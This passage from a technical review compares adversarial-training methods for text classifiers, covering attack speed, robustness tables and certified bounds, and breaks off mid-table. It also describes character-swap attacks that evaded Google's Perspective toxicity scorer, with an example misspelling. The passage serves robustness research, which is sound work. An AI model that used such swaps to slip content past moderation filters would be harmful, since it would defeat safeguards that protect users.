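| Charmer, n = 20 | 2L + 1 + 20\|V\| | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
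| Charmer, n = 1 | 2L + 1 + \|V\| | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 100 | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 40 | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

The more thorough version of Charmer took almost eight times as long and brought no benefit for training. LEAF with ρ = 50 lost 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. LEAF is 8.3 times as fast as the fastest Charmer with ρ = 20, roughly the order of magnitude the paper claims, but 4.7 times as fast with ρ = 50, the setting chosen for the main experiments. Charmer's times have a standard deviation of 29 seconds around a mean of 15, whereas LEAF's hardly vary.

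### Why the number of rounds can matter more than the number of queries

A graphics processor runs thousands of calculations at once, and a forward pass on one short text leaves most of it idle. Suppose the processor can handle 50 texts in the same time as one. An attack that makes 100 queries in two rounds of 50 then takes a tenth as long as an attack that makes 20 queries one at a time, each dependent on the result of the last.

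A program can also run a step-by-step search on many texts at once, but this is awkward to organise. Texts of different lengths have different numbers of candidates, and some searches end after one change while others continue to the limit, so the last rounds of a batch process only a few texts. In LEAF, every text has the same number of candidates and finishes in the same round. The benefit shows in its timings, where raising ρ from 20 to 50 meant 2.5 times as many evaluations but took only 1.8 times as long.

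Processing texts together saves time only until the processor is full. After that, doubling the number of texts doubles the time. The 1,000 random variants in Ivgi and Berant's experiment don't depend on each other, so they can also be processed together, but that many long film reviews take a long time however they are grouped, and training still took 249 times as long as usual. LEAF is fast because it combines large rounds with only 100 evaluations per text.

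With ρ = 1, LEAF makes one random change, with no alternatives to choose from. The experiments with synonyms did not include this method, which takes little compute. On a larger CLIP encoder, training with random changes raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, and training with ρ = 50 raised it by 18.7, from 44.5% to 63.2%. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from exposure to typing errors of any kind, and the rest from choosing harmful ones.

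Training on random changes helped the character-level news classifier in the HotFlip experiments far less, lowering the attack's success rate only from 98% to 96%. But that attack could change 10% of the characters, while the attack on CLIP could change only one. Training on random changes may remove many of a model's isolated weak spots without protecting it against an attack that combines 20 changes. The two models are also very different, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

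A one-letter change can turn one English word into another, and training the encoder to give the original and changed captions the same vector damages it. When such changes were allowed at ρ = 50, the larger CLIP model's accuracy on photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. LEAF therefore rejects changes that create new English words, which takes only a look-up in a word list and prevented most of this loss.

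### Networks trained to imitate an attack

Another way to avoid a search is to train a second network to predict its result. Gil and colleagues, whose tests on toxic comments appeared earlier, ran HotFlip on 13,815 comments. For each swap, they recorded the text, the position changed, and the new character. They then trained a network on between 46,000 and 64,000 of these records. The network reads a comment with a bidirectional LSTM, scores every position, and predicts which of 96 characters to put at the position with the highest score. It chooses swaps without using the classifier's gradients or a beam search.

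The best of these networks changed the classifier's answer after an average of 5.05 swaps, while HotFlip needed 4.6 with a beam of five texts and 4.5 with a beam of ten. At 12 milliseconds per swap, the network takes about 0.06 seconds per comment, which is 19 times as fast as HotFlip with the narrower beam and 39 times as fast as with the wider one. It was trained on examples from the slowest version of HotFlip, which checks its estimates by running the classifier. Networks trained on examples from the two plain beam searches needed 8.6 and 7.5 swaps. A trained network takes the same time per swap whichever search supplied its examples, so it is worth running a slow, thorough search once to produce them.

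Collecting attack records once may not be enough for adversarial training. At about 6.5 seconds per comment, collecting them from the slowest search took roughly 25 hours of computation. These records reflect the weaknesses of one fixed classifier, because Gil and colleagues used their networks only to attack finished models. A classifier that trains on the network's swaps will learn to resist them, and the network will then need new records from the real attack. If it needed a full set in every epoch, the procedure would take longer than using HotFlip directly. Even collecting new records for a tenth of the texts in each epoch would limit the speed-up to less than ten, however fast the network is.

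How often the network would need refreshing depends on how well its swaps transfer between classifiers. Gil and colleagues tested this on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity using a model that is not public. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labelled them toxic, then submitted them to Perspective. Its average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". In a comment altered by another of their networks, "sucks" became "xuxks", and Perspective's score dropped from 0.93 to 0.22. Some of what the network had learned therefore applies to character changes in general. But Perspective had not been trained on that network's output, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would perform against a classifier trained on its changes in every batch.

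### A generator that trains alongside the classifier

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) train the generator and the classifier together. Their generator is a network that takes a review and outputs a version of it. Its loss favours outputs that reproduce the review, stay close to its meaning and make a classifier give the wrong answer. They call the attack grey-box because it needs the classifier's gradients while the generator is being trained, but not afterwards.

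The third aim requires gradients to flow from the classifier back into the generator, but they cannot pass through a discrete choice of one word. The generator therefore outputs weights over the whole vocabulary at each position, with nearly all the weight on one word. The classifier receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, which is close to the embedding of a real word but can be differentiated with respect to the weights.

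Such a generator needs several corrections to keep it from simply reversing the review's sentiment. Two annotators found that only 12% of a sample of reviews altered by an early version clearly kept their original sentiment. Xu and colleagues then aimed for less confident errors, used counter-fitted embeddings, and had the generator rewrite only the few words with the highest attention weights in a classifier and copy the rest. These changes raised the share to 68%, and most of the remaining texts were unclear rather than reversed. In one review that warned readers to "avoid" a company when looking for a home, the generator replaced "avoid" with "canceling". The word version of HotFlip, which had no synonym set, turned "hard to deal with" into "ginko to deal with".

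Once trained, the generator took 0.03 seconds to alter a Yelp review of at most 50 tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for HotFlip and 1 second for TextFooler, with each attack tuned to leave the classifier about 75% accurate. At these speeds, altering all 407,298 training reviews once would take about 3.4 hours with the generator, 34 hours with HotFlip and almost five days with TextFooler. These times exclude training the generator, which Xu and colleagues note is an additional step.

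The defence uses two copies of the classifier. The generator learns to fool the first copy, which stays fixed, while the second copy trains on both the original and the generated reviews. The second copy is updated twice after each update of the generator's attack. The next table compares the second copy with classifiers trained on a fixed set of HotFlip or TextFooler examples, one per review. All the classifiers are LSTMs.

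| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| With HotFlip examples | 96.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| With TextFooler examples | 96.9% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Jointly with the generator | 97.2% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Joint training gave the highest accuracy in every column, but the gain against TextFooler, the attack with the most natural substitutions, was only 2.9 points. The comparison also favours the generator, because its altered reviews kept changing during training while the other two sets stayed fixed, so part of its lead may not come from better examples. Training on HotFlip examples made the model more vulnerable to HotFlip, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the examples' poor quality.

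The design also mostly sidesteps the problem of refreshing the generator. The attacking steps train the generator against the fixed copy of the classifier. The other steps update the generator and the learning classifier together to lower that classifier's loss. No step trains the generator to find the weaknesses that remain in the improved classifier, although finding them is the purpose of repeating an attack during training. Attacking the current copy would be closer to standard adversarial training, but it would require keeping two changing networks in balance.

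### Attacking fewer texts, less often

The remaining way to save time is to keep a slow attack and run it less. Yoo and Qi do this in three ways in A2T. They use ordinary training for the first of their four epochs. Before each of the other three, they run the attack once for the whole epoch, so every available graphics processor can work on the attack and then on the training. They also collect adversarial examples for only a fraction γ of the training set.

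To choose γ, Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDB with values from 0 to 1. The most robust model came from γ = 0.2, or 4,000 adversarial examples for 20,000 reviews. Larger values did not reliably improve robustness, and the results changed little between settings. They conclude that a small γ is a safe way to save time.

The way the program fills the quota may explain some of this. It skips reviews on which the attack fails and tries others, but it goes through the training set at most once per epoch. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against the ordinary model. At that rate, one pass yields examples for at most 43% of the set, so all values of γ above 0.43 would produce the same training data. Against the finished model, the attack succeeded on 12.7%, and at that rate even a target of 20% would be out of reach. Success rates on training reviews may differ, and the attack is allowed fewer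 queries during training, but values of γ in the upper half of the range probably did not test the effect of using more examples.

The same calculation shows that a small γ saves less as training goes on. Collecting 4,000 examples takes about 9,300 attacks at first. Once the success rate falls below 20%, the program attacks all 20,000 reviews in every epoch and still collects fewer than 4,000 examples.

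Generating adversarial examples less often has another drawback. The model keeps changing while the examples stay the same, so they can become easy for it even while it remains vulnerable to new ones. Yoo and Qi tested a model trained with A2T on adversarial examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT model. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the old TextFooler examples correctly, almost the same as its 94.5% on unaltered reviews, but a new TextFooler attack on this model succeeded on 66% of the reviews. The old examples remained harder on the short sentences of MR, where the model classified only 57.6% of them correctly.

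Training on outdated examples therefore adds computation for little gain. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, accuracy under attack on IMDB was 24.6 points lower when BFF ran once than when it ran at every step, and 18.4 points lower for TextFooler. Some of this gap comes from variety, because three epochs with an attack at every step supply three altered versions of each review. Increasing the number of random variants from one to four, with no attack involved, raised accuracy from 50.3% to 57.0%. If additional adversarial examples help to a similar degree, variety explains about a quarter of the gap for BFF, and most of the rest comes from generating examples against the current model.

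Running the attack before each epoch lies between these two schedules. The examples are fresh at the start of the epoch and several hundred updates old by the end. Yoo and Qi did not compare this schedule with an attack at every step, so it is unknown how much harm comes from letting examples age for an epoch. The harm should be largest in the first adversarial epoch, when the model changes fastest, and for long texts, where an attack can find many other weaknesses.

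## Does perturbing word vectors instead of words avoid the cost?

Adding noise to word embeddings removes the search for replacement words, because the attack never turns the shifted vectors back into text. The attack takes a fixed number of gradient steps, so the amount of computation is predictable, but a classifier trained on this noise may not resist attacks that replace words.

### Noise for accuracy, then for robustness

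The method began as a way to make classifiers more accurate on unaltered text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained LSTM networks on film reviews and other texts, taking one gradient step on the embeddings at each update:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{v(x)}L(f_\theta(v(x)),y)$$

Dividing the gradient by its length makes the noise exactly ε long, so the gradient determines only the noise's direction. Training could make this noise harmless by enlarging all the embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues keep the embeddings at a fixed scale.

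They describe the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the shifted vectors match no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings. They aimed to reduce errors on clean text. A variant that penalises any change in the predicted probabilities cut the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. The penalty needs no labels, so the model can also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Random noise did worse in every comparison. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a step along it barely changes the loss. A follow-up, *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), also reports error rates on clean reviews, with 6.08% for its method and 6.12% for the original.

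In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the same aim but used several gradient steps and larger models. Like the "free" method for images, FreeLB takes the gradients for the noise and for the model's parameters from the same backward pass. It averages the parameter gradients over K steps, then updates the model once. The free method updates the model after every step, so each new noise vector is based on a gradient from a slightly outdated model. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4.

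Zhu and colleagues also tested robustness, but only to noise in the embeddings. They used 2,000 steps of PGD to search for the largest rise in loss near each text, and the rise was smaller after FreeLB than after PGD training on all three tasks they examined. They argue that an attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than one on text, because it can make changes that no edit to the text can. That is true only if the noise is allowed to be large enough to change one word's embedding into another's, and they keep it small to preserve the meaning.

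### Counting the passes

As explained earlier, PGD with T steps needs T + 1 backward passes per text: T for the noise and one for the update. The other methods differ only in the number of steps and in whether they reuse the gradients:

| Training | Backward passes per text per epoch | With ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | – |
| One-step noise | 2 | – |
| FreeLB, K steps | K | 10 |
| PGD, T steps | T + 1 | 11 |

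Yang and colleagues report that one epoch of training BERT on IMDB with ten-step PGD takes two hours on a single TITAN RTX graphics card. If backward passes account for nearly all of that time, an epoch would take about 22 minutes with one-step noise and about 11 minutes with ordinary training.

Reusing the gradients therefore saves only one pass in eleven. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found FreeLB 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as PGD, and ordinary fine-tuning 6.8 to 10.1 times as fast as PGD. Zhu and colleagues themselves conclude that adversarial training still has a "significant overhead". The "free" in FreeLB refers to the additional training signal, which requires no more computation than PGD alone.

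### How small noise can protect against whole words

In the earlier two-coordinate example, "good" was at (2, 2), "decent" at (2.5, 3) and "bad" at (1, 2.5), so "decent" and "bad" are both 1.12 away from "good". Noise added to "good" must be at least that large to reach "decent", but it can then also reach "bad", and training on it would teach the classifier to treat "bad" as "good".

It can still help, because it makes the loss less sensitive to the embeddings in general. For a short step in the direction of the gradient, the loss on the noisy text is approximately

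$$L(f_\theta(v(x)+\delta),y)\;\approx\;L(f_\theta(v(x)),y)+\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Lowering this loss also shortens the gradient. The first-order estimate for replacing word a with word b was $(w_b-w_a)\cdot g$, where g is now the gradient at that word's position. This estimate cannot exceed the distance between the two word vectors multiplied by the length of g, so a shorter gradient lowers the bound for every swap, whichever synonym list an attacker uses. If training halved the gradient at "good", which was (−0.4, 0.6), the estimated effect of replacing "good" with "decent" would fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

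The noise flattens the loss close to the original word, but this does not guarantee protection because the loss can still rise steeply further away, as it did on the way to "decent". In the HotFlip experiments, training with noise in the character embeddings protected the classifier much less than training on real altered texts did.

### Fast Adversarial Training

Yang and colleagues use noise specifically as a defence. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), takes a single gradient step and starts it from a point that depends on the previous epoch:

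$$\delta^0=\frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot\text{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{n\,d}}$$

Here δ′ is the noise that the same text received in the previous epoch, n is the number of words, and d is the number of values in each embedding. U(0, ε₀) stands for random sizes between 0 and ε₀, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The starting point keeps the directions of δ′ but has random sizes. From there, FAT takes one step of length ε along the gradient.

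Two measurements on 1,000 IMDB reviews support this design. Yang and colleagues compared the sign of every value in the noise after one gradient step with its sign after several steps. Over 90% of the signs agreed, both for a normally fine-tuned BERT model and for one trained with PGD. Between one epoch of FAT and the next, 77% to 97% of the signs agreed. Chance would give about 50%. The comparison ignores the sizes of the values, so it shows that the directions are similar but doesn't show that single-step and multi-step noise are equally harmful.

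FAT has to store the old directions for the whole training set. With 25,000 reviews of 268 words and 768 values per word, that is about 5.1 billion signs, or 0.6 GB at one bit each. Storing the full noise as 32-bit numbers would take about 21 GB.

The next table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. QNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The results for ordinary fine-tuning and PGD come from an earlier paper, which used five PGD steps.

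| Training | Epochs | Backward passes per text | IMDB | AG's News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | – | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| PGD, five steps | 10 | 60 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT | 10 | 20 | 37.8% | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| FAT | 30 | 60 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

After ten epochs, FAT matched PGD on AG's News and QNLI with a third of the passes. On IMDB, FAT was 13.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning after ten epochs, and the next 20 epochs added 33 points, or 71% of the total gain. The extra epochs supplied 60% of the gain on AG's News and 45% on QNLI.

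PGD also benefits from more epochs. When Yang and colleagues trained every method on IMDB for 30 epochs, PGD scored slightly higher than one-step noise with a random start and slightly lower than FAT, but took about three times as long. A single step therefore helps because it leaves time for more epochs, not because it produces better noise. The starting direction helps less. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 67.3% to 70.8% on IMDB and from 60.8% to 62.3% on AG's News, but slightly lowered accuracy under the other two attacks on AG's News.

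The table probably understates how much PGD helps. PGD helped far more when Yang and colleagues trained the PGD models themselves. On DBpedia, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.0% to 66.5% with PGD and to 92.0% with FAT. On IMDB, RoBERTa's rose from 14.5% to 49.4% with PGD and to 74.4% with FAT. The experiments also don't include a model fine-tuned normally for 30 epochs, which would show how much of the gain comes from training longer rather than from the noise.

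The number of passes per epoch doesn't reflect this need for longer training. Thirty epochs of FAT take 60 backward passes per text, six times as many as ten ordinary epochs. Clean accuracy levels off after several epochs, so someone who doesn't need robustness could stop before the tenth.

An earlier version of the paper, *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, includes a variant that would reduce computation further. It computes new noise for each text once every I epochs and reuses it in between, so each text needs an average of 1 + 1/I backward passes per epoch. With I = 5, training would need 20% more backward passes than ordinary training. The paper reports that robustness does not fall much.

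### Does the protection extend to real edits?

FAT's results are direct evidence that training with noise added to word vectors can protect against changed words, even when the noisy vectors match no real text. The models trained without a synonym list, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose their replacements in different ways. BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 20.3% to 55.1% under BERT-Attack, and from 48.7% to 75.0% under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word substitutions.

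A model can also resist black-box attacks that use few queries but remain weak against a more direct search. Yang and colleagues therefore tried GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to optimise a probability distribution over altered texts. Under this attack, the ordinary model classified 0.4% of IMDB reviews correctly, and the FAT model 46.8%. On AG's News, the figures were 0.4% and 26.5%. Noise helped against this attack too, but the FAT model still misclassified more than half of the texts in each dataset.

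The protection hardly extends to rephrased sentences. Under MAYA, an attack that combines rephrasing with word substitutions, accuracy on IMDB rose only from 4.3% to 8.8%. Rephrasing can change many word vectors by large amounts at once, so a loss that is flat near the original text may offer little protection.

The amount of noise also matters. FAT scales the gradient over the whole text to a length of ε = 0.2. Spread evenly over a 268-word review, this noise moves each word vector by only about 0.012, almost certainly much less than the distance to any other word. Accuracy under TextFooler stayed fairly stable for ε between 0.1 and 0.4, then fell along with clean accuracy as ε increased towards 1. This fits the explanation that the noise works by flattening the loss rather than by reaching the substitute words. Too little noise can also be a problem. FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that Li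 and colleagues tested with larger noise, reached 45.3% on IMDB, compared with 29.0% for FreeLB.

### Pruning the model early

Xi and colleagues save time by using adversarial training only to decide which parts of the model to keep. They build on the idea that a large network contains smaller subnetworks, called "tickets", that train as well as the whole. Their method finds a robust ticket early in training:

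1. Give each attention head and each intermediate neuron in BERT an importance coefficient. (Attention heads combine information from different words.)
2. Train on PGD noise with a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero.
3. Every 0.05 epochs, list the parts that pruning would remove, and stop once this list has hardly changed five times in a row.
4. Remove the least important parts, reset the remaining parameters to their pretrained values and fine-tune on ordinary text.

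The list usually settles after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, so the compute-intensive noise is needed for only that fraction of a pass through the data. Removing whole heads and neurons also makes the model faster. On IMDB, pruning reduced the model from 85 million parameters to 58 million.

Xi and colleagues report speed-ups of about 7 to 13 times over PGD. The overhead ratios below are relative to their figures for ordinary fine-tuning. EarlyBERT prunes in a similar way but without adversarial noise.

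| Training | Overhead ratio: IMDB / SST-2 / AG's News | Accuracy under TextFooler: IMDB / SST-2 / AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 / 1 / 1 | 11.8% / 17.9% / 28.6% |
| PGD | 9.4 / 10.1 / 6.8 | 30.2% / 18.1% / 36.8% |
| FreeLB | 7.8 / 7.2 / 5.2 | 35.0% / 29.4% / 34.8% |
| EarlyBERT | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.94 | 3.4% / 13.4% / 32.8% |
| Robust early-bird ticket | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.97 | 63.8% / 28.8% / 41.0% |

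On IMDB, training took a quarter less time than ordinary fine-tuning, a speed-up of 1.3 times rather than 12.6. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 91.8% compared with 92.05%.

EarlyBERT and the robust ticket keep the same number of parameters on IMDB, and both end with ordinary fine-tuning, yet EarlyBERT has 3.4% accuracy under TextFooler and the robust ticket has 63.8%. The choice of which heads and neurons to keep seems to matter much more than one would expect. However, the large gain is specific to IMDB. On SST-2 the ticket does no better than FreeLB, and on AG's News its accuracy under TextBugger is 50.0%, below PGD's 56.4%.

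### Covering every synonym at once

If the synonym set is known, training can cover a region that fits it better than a circle does. ASCC, a method from 2021, replaces each word with a weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms:

$$\hat v_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v(u_{ij}),\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

The words u_ij are the options at position i, and the attack uses gradients to find the weights a_ij that raise the loss most. All possible weighted averages of the options form their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every option. In the earlier example, the options for "good" were "good" at (2, 2), "decent" at (2.5, 3), "fine" at (1.5, 2.5) and "great" at (3, 1.5). Their hull contains "decent" but not "bad", whereas a circle around "good" could not separate the two.

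Every text made from permitted synonyms lies within these hulls. A review of 200 words with eight synonyms each has about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰ such texts, but the attack only has to adjust 200 × 9 = 1,800 weights, one for each original word and synonym. The attack may still miss the worst combination, so training against it doesn't guarantee robustness.

The attack also needs repeated gradient steps. Yang and colleagues compared ASCC with FAT for RoBERTa on IMDB after equal training times:

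| Training time | ASCC: accuracy under TextFooler | FAT: accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| About 7 hours | 18.3% | 64.9% |
| About 10 hours | 51.9% | 74.4% |

ASCC was still improving quickly, so ten hours may not have been enough. It also trained on its own synonym list, which differs from the one TextFooler uses.

Results on smaller networks allow a comparison with training on real texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists results for several defences on IMDB, each allowed at most eight synonyms per word. Its figures for ATFL, the method that trains on FGPM's altered texts, are identical to the earlier ones from Yang, Wang and He, so Bouri and Saoud probably did not train that model themselves. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack and then under PWWS.

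| Training | CNN | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% / 0.6% | 89.1% / 0.2% |
| ATFL (real altered texts) | 85.0% / 63.6% | 85.1% / 72.2% |
| ASCC (convex hull) | 84.8% / 74.0% | 84.3% / 74.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% / 75.9% | 77.6% / 67.5% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% / 76.3% | 89.6% / 76.8% |

ASCC did better than ATFL on both networks here. On Yahoo! Answers, ATFL led on the CNN, 62.5% to 58.4%, and they tied on the LSTM at 61.7%. Training on averages of word vectors therefore seems to protect about as well as training on real altered texts when the attack uses the same kind of synonyms as the training did.

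### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, which researchers applied to word substitutions in 2019, replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every permitted text. For each word, it sets a lower and an upper limit on every coordinate of the permitted options' vectors. It then calculates limits for each value in the network, layer by layer. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no permitted substitution can change the answer. Training minimises the loss for the worst scores within these limits.

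For "good", both coordinates of the box run from 1.5 to 3. Suppose the classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels the text positive if the score is above 0.25. The four real options score 2, 2, 0.5 and 4.5, so the classifier labels the text positive for all of them. The box's lowest score is 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0, at a corner where there is no word. Because this score is below 0.25, the method cannot confirm that the label is safe, even though none of the real options changes it.

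This kind of slack builds up from layer to layer, and training has to compensate by making the network less responsive. In the table above, interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on the CNN and 11.5 on the LSTM. On Yahoo! Answers, the LSTM's clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

Training time with interval bounds depends heavily on the architecture. Bouri and Saoud found that an IMDB epoch on one A100 graphics card took 5 seconds for the CNN and 4 minutes 53 seconds for the bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM has to compute the bounds one word after another, while a CNN can process all the words in parallel. They give no times for ordinary training, so we can't calculate how many times slower the bounds make it.

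### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud propose a different calculation that needs neither an attack nor a synonym list during training. A growth bound matrix M contains an upper limit on how strongly each input value can affect each output value, for every input in the region considered:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le M_{ij}\quad\Rightarrow\quad |F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

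Here F is the part of the network after the embeddings, and δ can be as large as the difference between two words' vectors. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries of M. This is similar to training on noise, which makes the gradient smaller at the text itself, but this method limits the gradient throughout the region.

For a CNN, the entries of M come directly from the filter weights, so they take little time to compute. An IMDB epoch took 2 seconds for the CNN, 2.5 times as fast as with interval bounds, and 25 seconds for the LSTM, nearly 12 times as fast. Both networks had slightly higher clean accuracy than with ordinary training.

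The guarantee is weaker than the term "certified" suggests. Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, but the same figure appears in their results as accuracy under a particle swarm optimisation attack, and surviving one attack doesn't prove that all others would fail. For the LSTM, they also compute the limit only for the last step in each direction. A change to an early word passes through many steps, so limiting its effect at one step does not by itself limit its effect on the final answer.

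The growth bound must be derived separately for each type of network. Bouri and Saoud derive it for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a network that processes sequences through a running state, but not for the attention layers in BERT. In their BERT experiment, BERT only converts the text into vectors, its parameters stay fixed, and the bound applies to the smaller network on top. Accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, compared with 10.3% for the BERT baseline, though it is unclear whether the baseline also kept BERT fixed. The bound does not limit how far BERT's vectors move when a word changes, so it does not guarantee the measured accuracy. S4 benefited less, reaching 52.6% under TextFooler.

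*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. This addresses the curvature that made the effect of "decent" larger than its first-order estimate. The paper derives the limits only for LSTMs and CNNs. A CNN also needs a smooth activation function such as tanh, because with ReLU the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the extra term has no effect.

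Bouri and colleagues report improvements of up to 23.4 percentage points over the earlier growth bounds, but the two sets of results are measured differently. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, while the 2025 experiments used randomly chosen test texts. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets roughly comparable. The table does this for the particle swarm attack.

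| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy: 2025 / 2026 | Under attack, 2025 | Under attack, 2026, as reported | Under attack, 2026, over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% / 79.4% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% / 88.4% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.8% / 63.3% | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 73.0% / 66.4% | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

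On this scale, the newer method does worse in all four cases, and the same is true under PWWS and the genetic attack. It makes the model's correct answers harder to change, but the model gives fewer of them before any attack.

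## Does training on a fast attack protect against a slow one?

Most of the faster methods save time by searching less. A2T tries at most 20 substitutes per word, LEAF samples positions and characters at random, and FAT takes a single gradient step. A short search often misses the text on which the model does worst, so the model may learn to resist only the examples the search finds. An attacker who searches longer or uses other words could still fool it.

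The case for fast attacks is that many examples aimed at the model's current weaknesses may help more than a few very hard ones aimed at weaknesses it no longer has. In the LEAF paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that researchers don't train image models on the strongest attacks because those take too long, and that training on PGD also protects against stronger attacks. Ivgi and Berant's IMDB results suggest the same for text. Running TextFooler at every training step took about as long as running the more thorough BFF search once, but accuracy under attack was 67.4% with TextFooler and 54.3% with BFF.

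In LEAF's own tests, the CLIP encoder trained on its quick search also did nearly as well against Charmer as one trained on Charmer. LEAF changes only one character per text in training, but the encoder trained this way still did better than the original encoder when Charmer could change up to five.

In these experiments, though, the training and test attacks used the same kinds of changes. The results show that training on a short search can help a model resist a longer search through similar texts, but an attack with different substitutes is a harder test.

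### How A2T-trained models did under other attacks

Yoo and Qi tested their models against four attacks not used in training. TextFooler takes its substitutes from the same counter-fitted embedding as A2T but has looser filters. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT's language model, PWWS from the dictionary WordNet, and particle swarm optimisation from HowNet. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training.

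| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% / 66.0% | 91.6% / 90.6% | 55.9% / 57.9% | 97.5% / 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% / 46.7% | 52.6% / 51.5% | 37.8% / 34.4% | 76.7% / 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% / 70.9% | 82.1% / 80.4% | 67.9% / 65.4% | 98.5% / 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% / 16.5% | 81.6% / 73.2% | 40.3% / 26.4% | 92.1% / 89.1% |

Counting the same tests on RoBERTa, the success rate fell in 30 of 32 comparisons. On IMDB it fell by 14 to 27 points. The drop was nearly as large for PWWS as for TextFooler, so the model learned more than A2T's own synonym pairs. TextFooler still fooled the trained model on two thirds of the reviews. On the other three datasets, most changes were under six points. The rise on Yelp is small enough to be due to chance, since each test used 1,000 texts.

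Text length may explain part of the difference. A2T can change up to 10% of the words, which is 20 words in a 200-word review but only two in a 20-word MR sentence. Training on altered reviews therefore exposes the model to many substitutions per example. With MR, TextFooler can go beyond anything in the training data by changing three words in a sentence of that length.

The number of examples may matter too. MR has 8,500 training sentences, and one pass through them yields about 1,100 adversarial examples at A2T's final success rate of 13.2%. The same calculation gives about 2,500 for IMDB. But SNLI has 550,000 training pairs and gained little, and Yelp reviews are much longer than MR sentences, so neither explanation fits all four datasets.

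TextFooler's looser filters can let through a substitution that reverses a sentence's meaning, and a good model should then change its answer. If many of the attack's successes on MR are of this kind, no sound training method could lower its success rate by much.

The choice of substitutes strongly affects how well protection carries over from one attack to another. A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT's language model. On SNLI, training with A2T greatly lowered A2T's success rate but lowered A2T-MLM's only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training with A2T-MLM lowered A2T-MLM's success rate to 37.1% but lowered A2T's only from 53.3% to 47.2%.

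The protection transferred better on IMDB, where A2T training lowered A2T-MLM's success rate from 76.6% to 61.7%. However, SSMBA, a data-augmentation method that adds new training texts without attacking the classifier, lowered it to 59.6%. Some of the protection against unfamiliar attacks may therefore come from more varied training text rather than from adversarial examples.

### Five steps in training, 200 in the test

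Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained on a short version of their attack, TextGrad, and tested with a much longer one. TextGrad assigns a probability to changing each token and to choosing each candidate replacement. At every step, it samples 20 texts from these probabilities, computes the classifier's gradients on them, and uses the average gradient to make damaging changes more likely. The candidates come from a masked language model, as in BAE.

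The attack took five steps from one starting point during training and 20 steps from each of ten starting points during testing, or up to 40 times as many steps in total. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2.

| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
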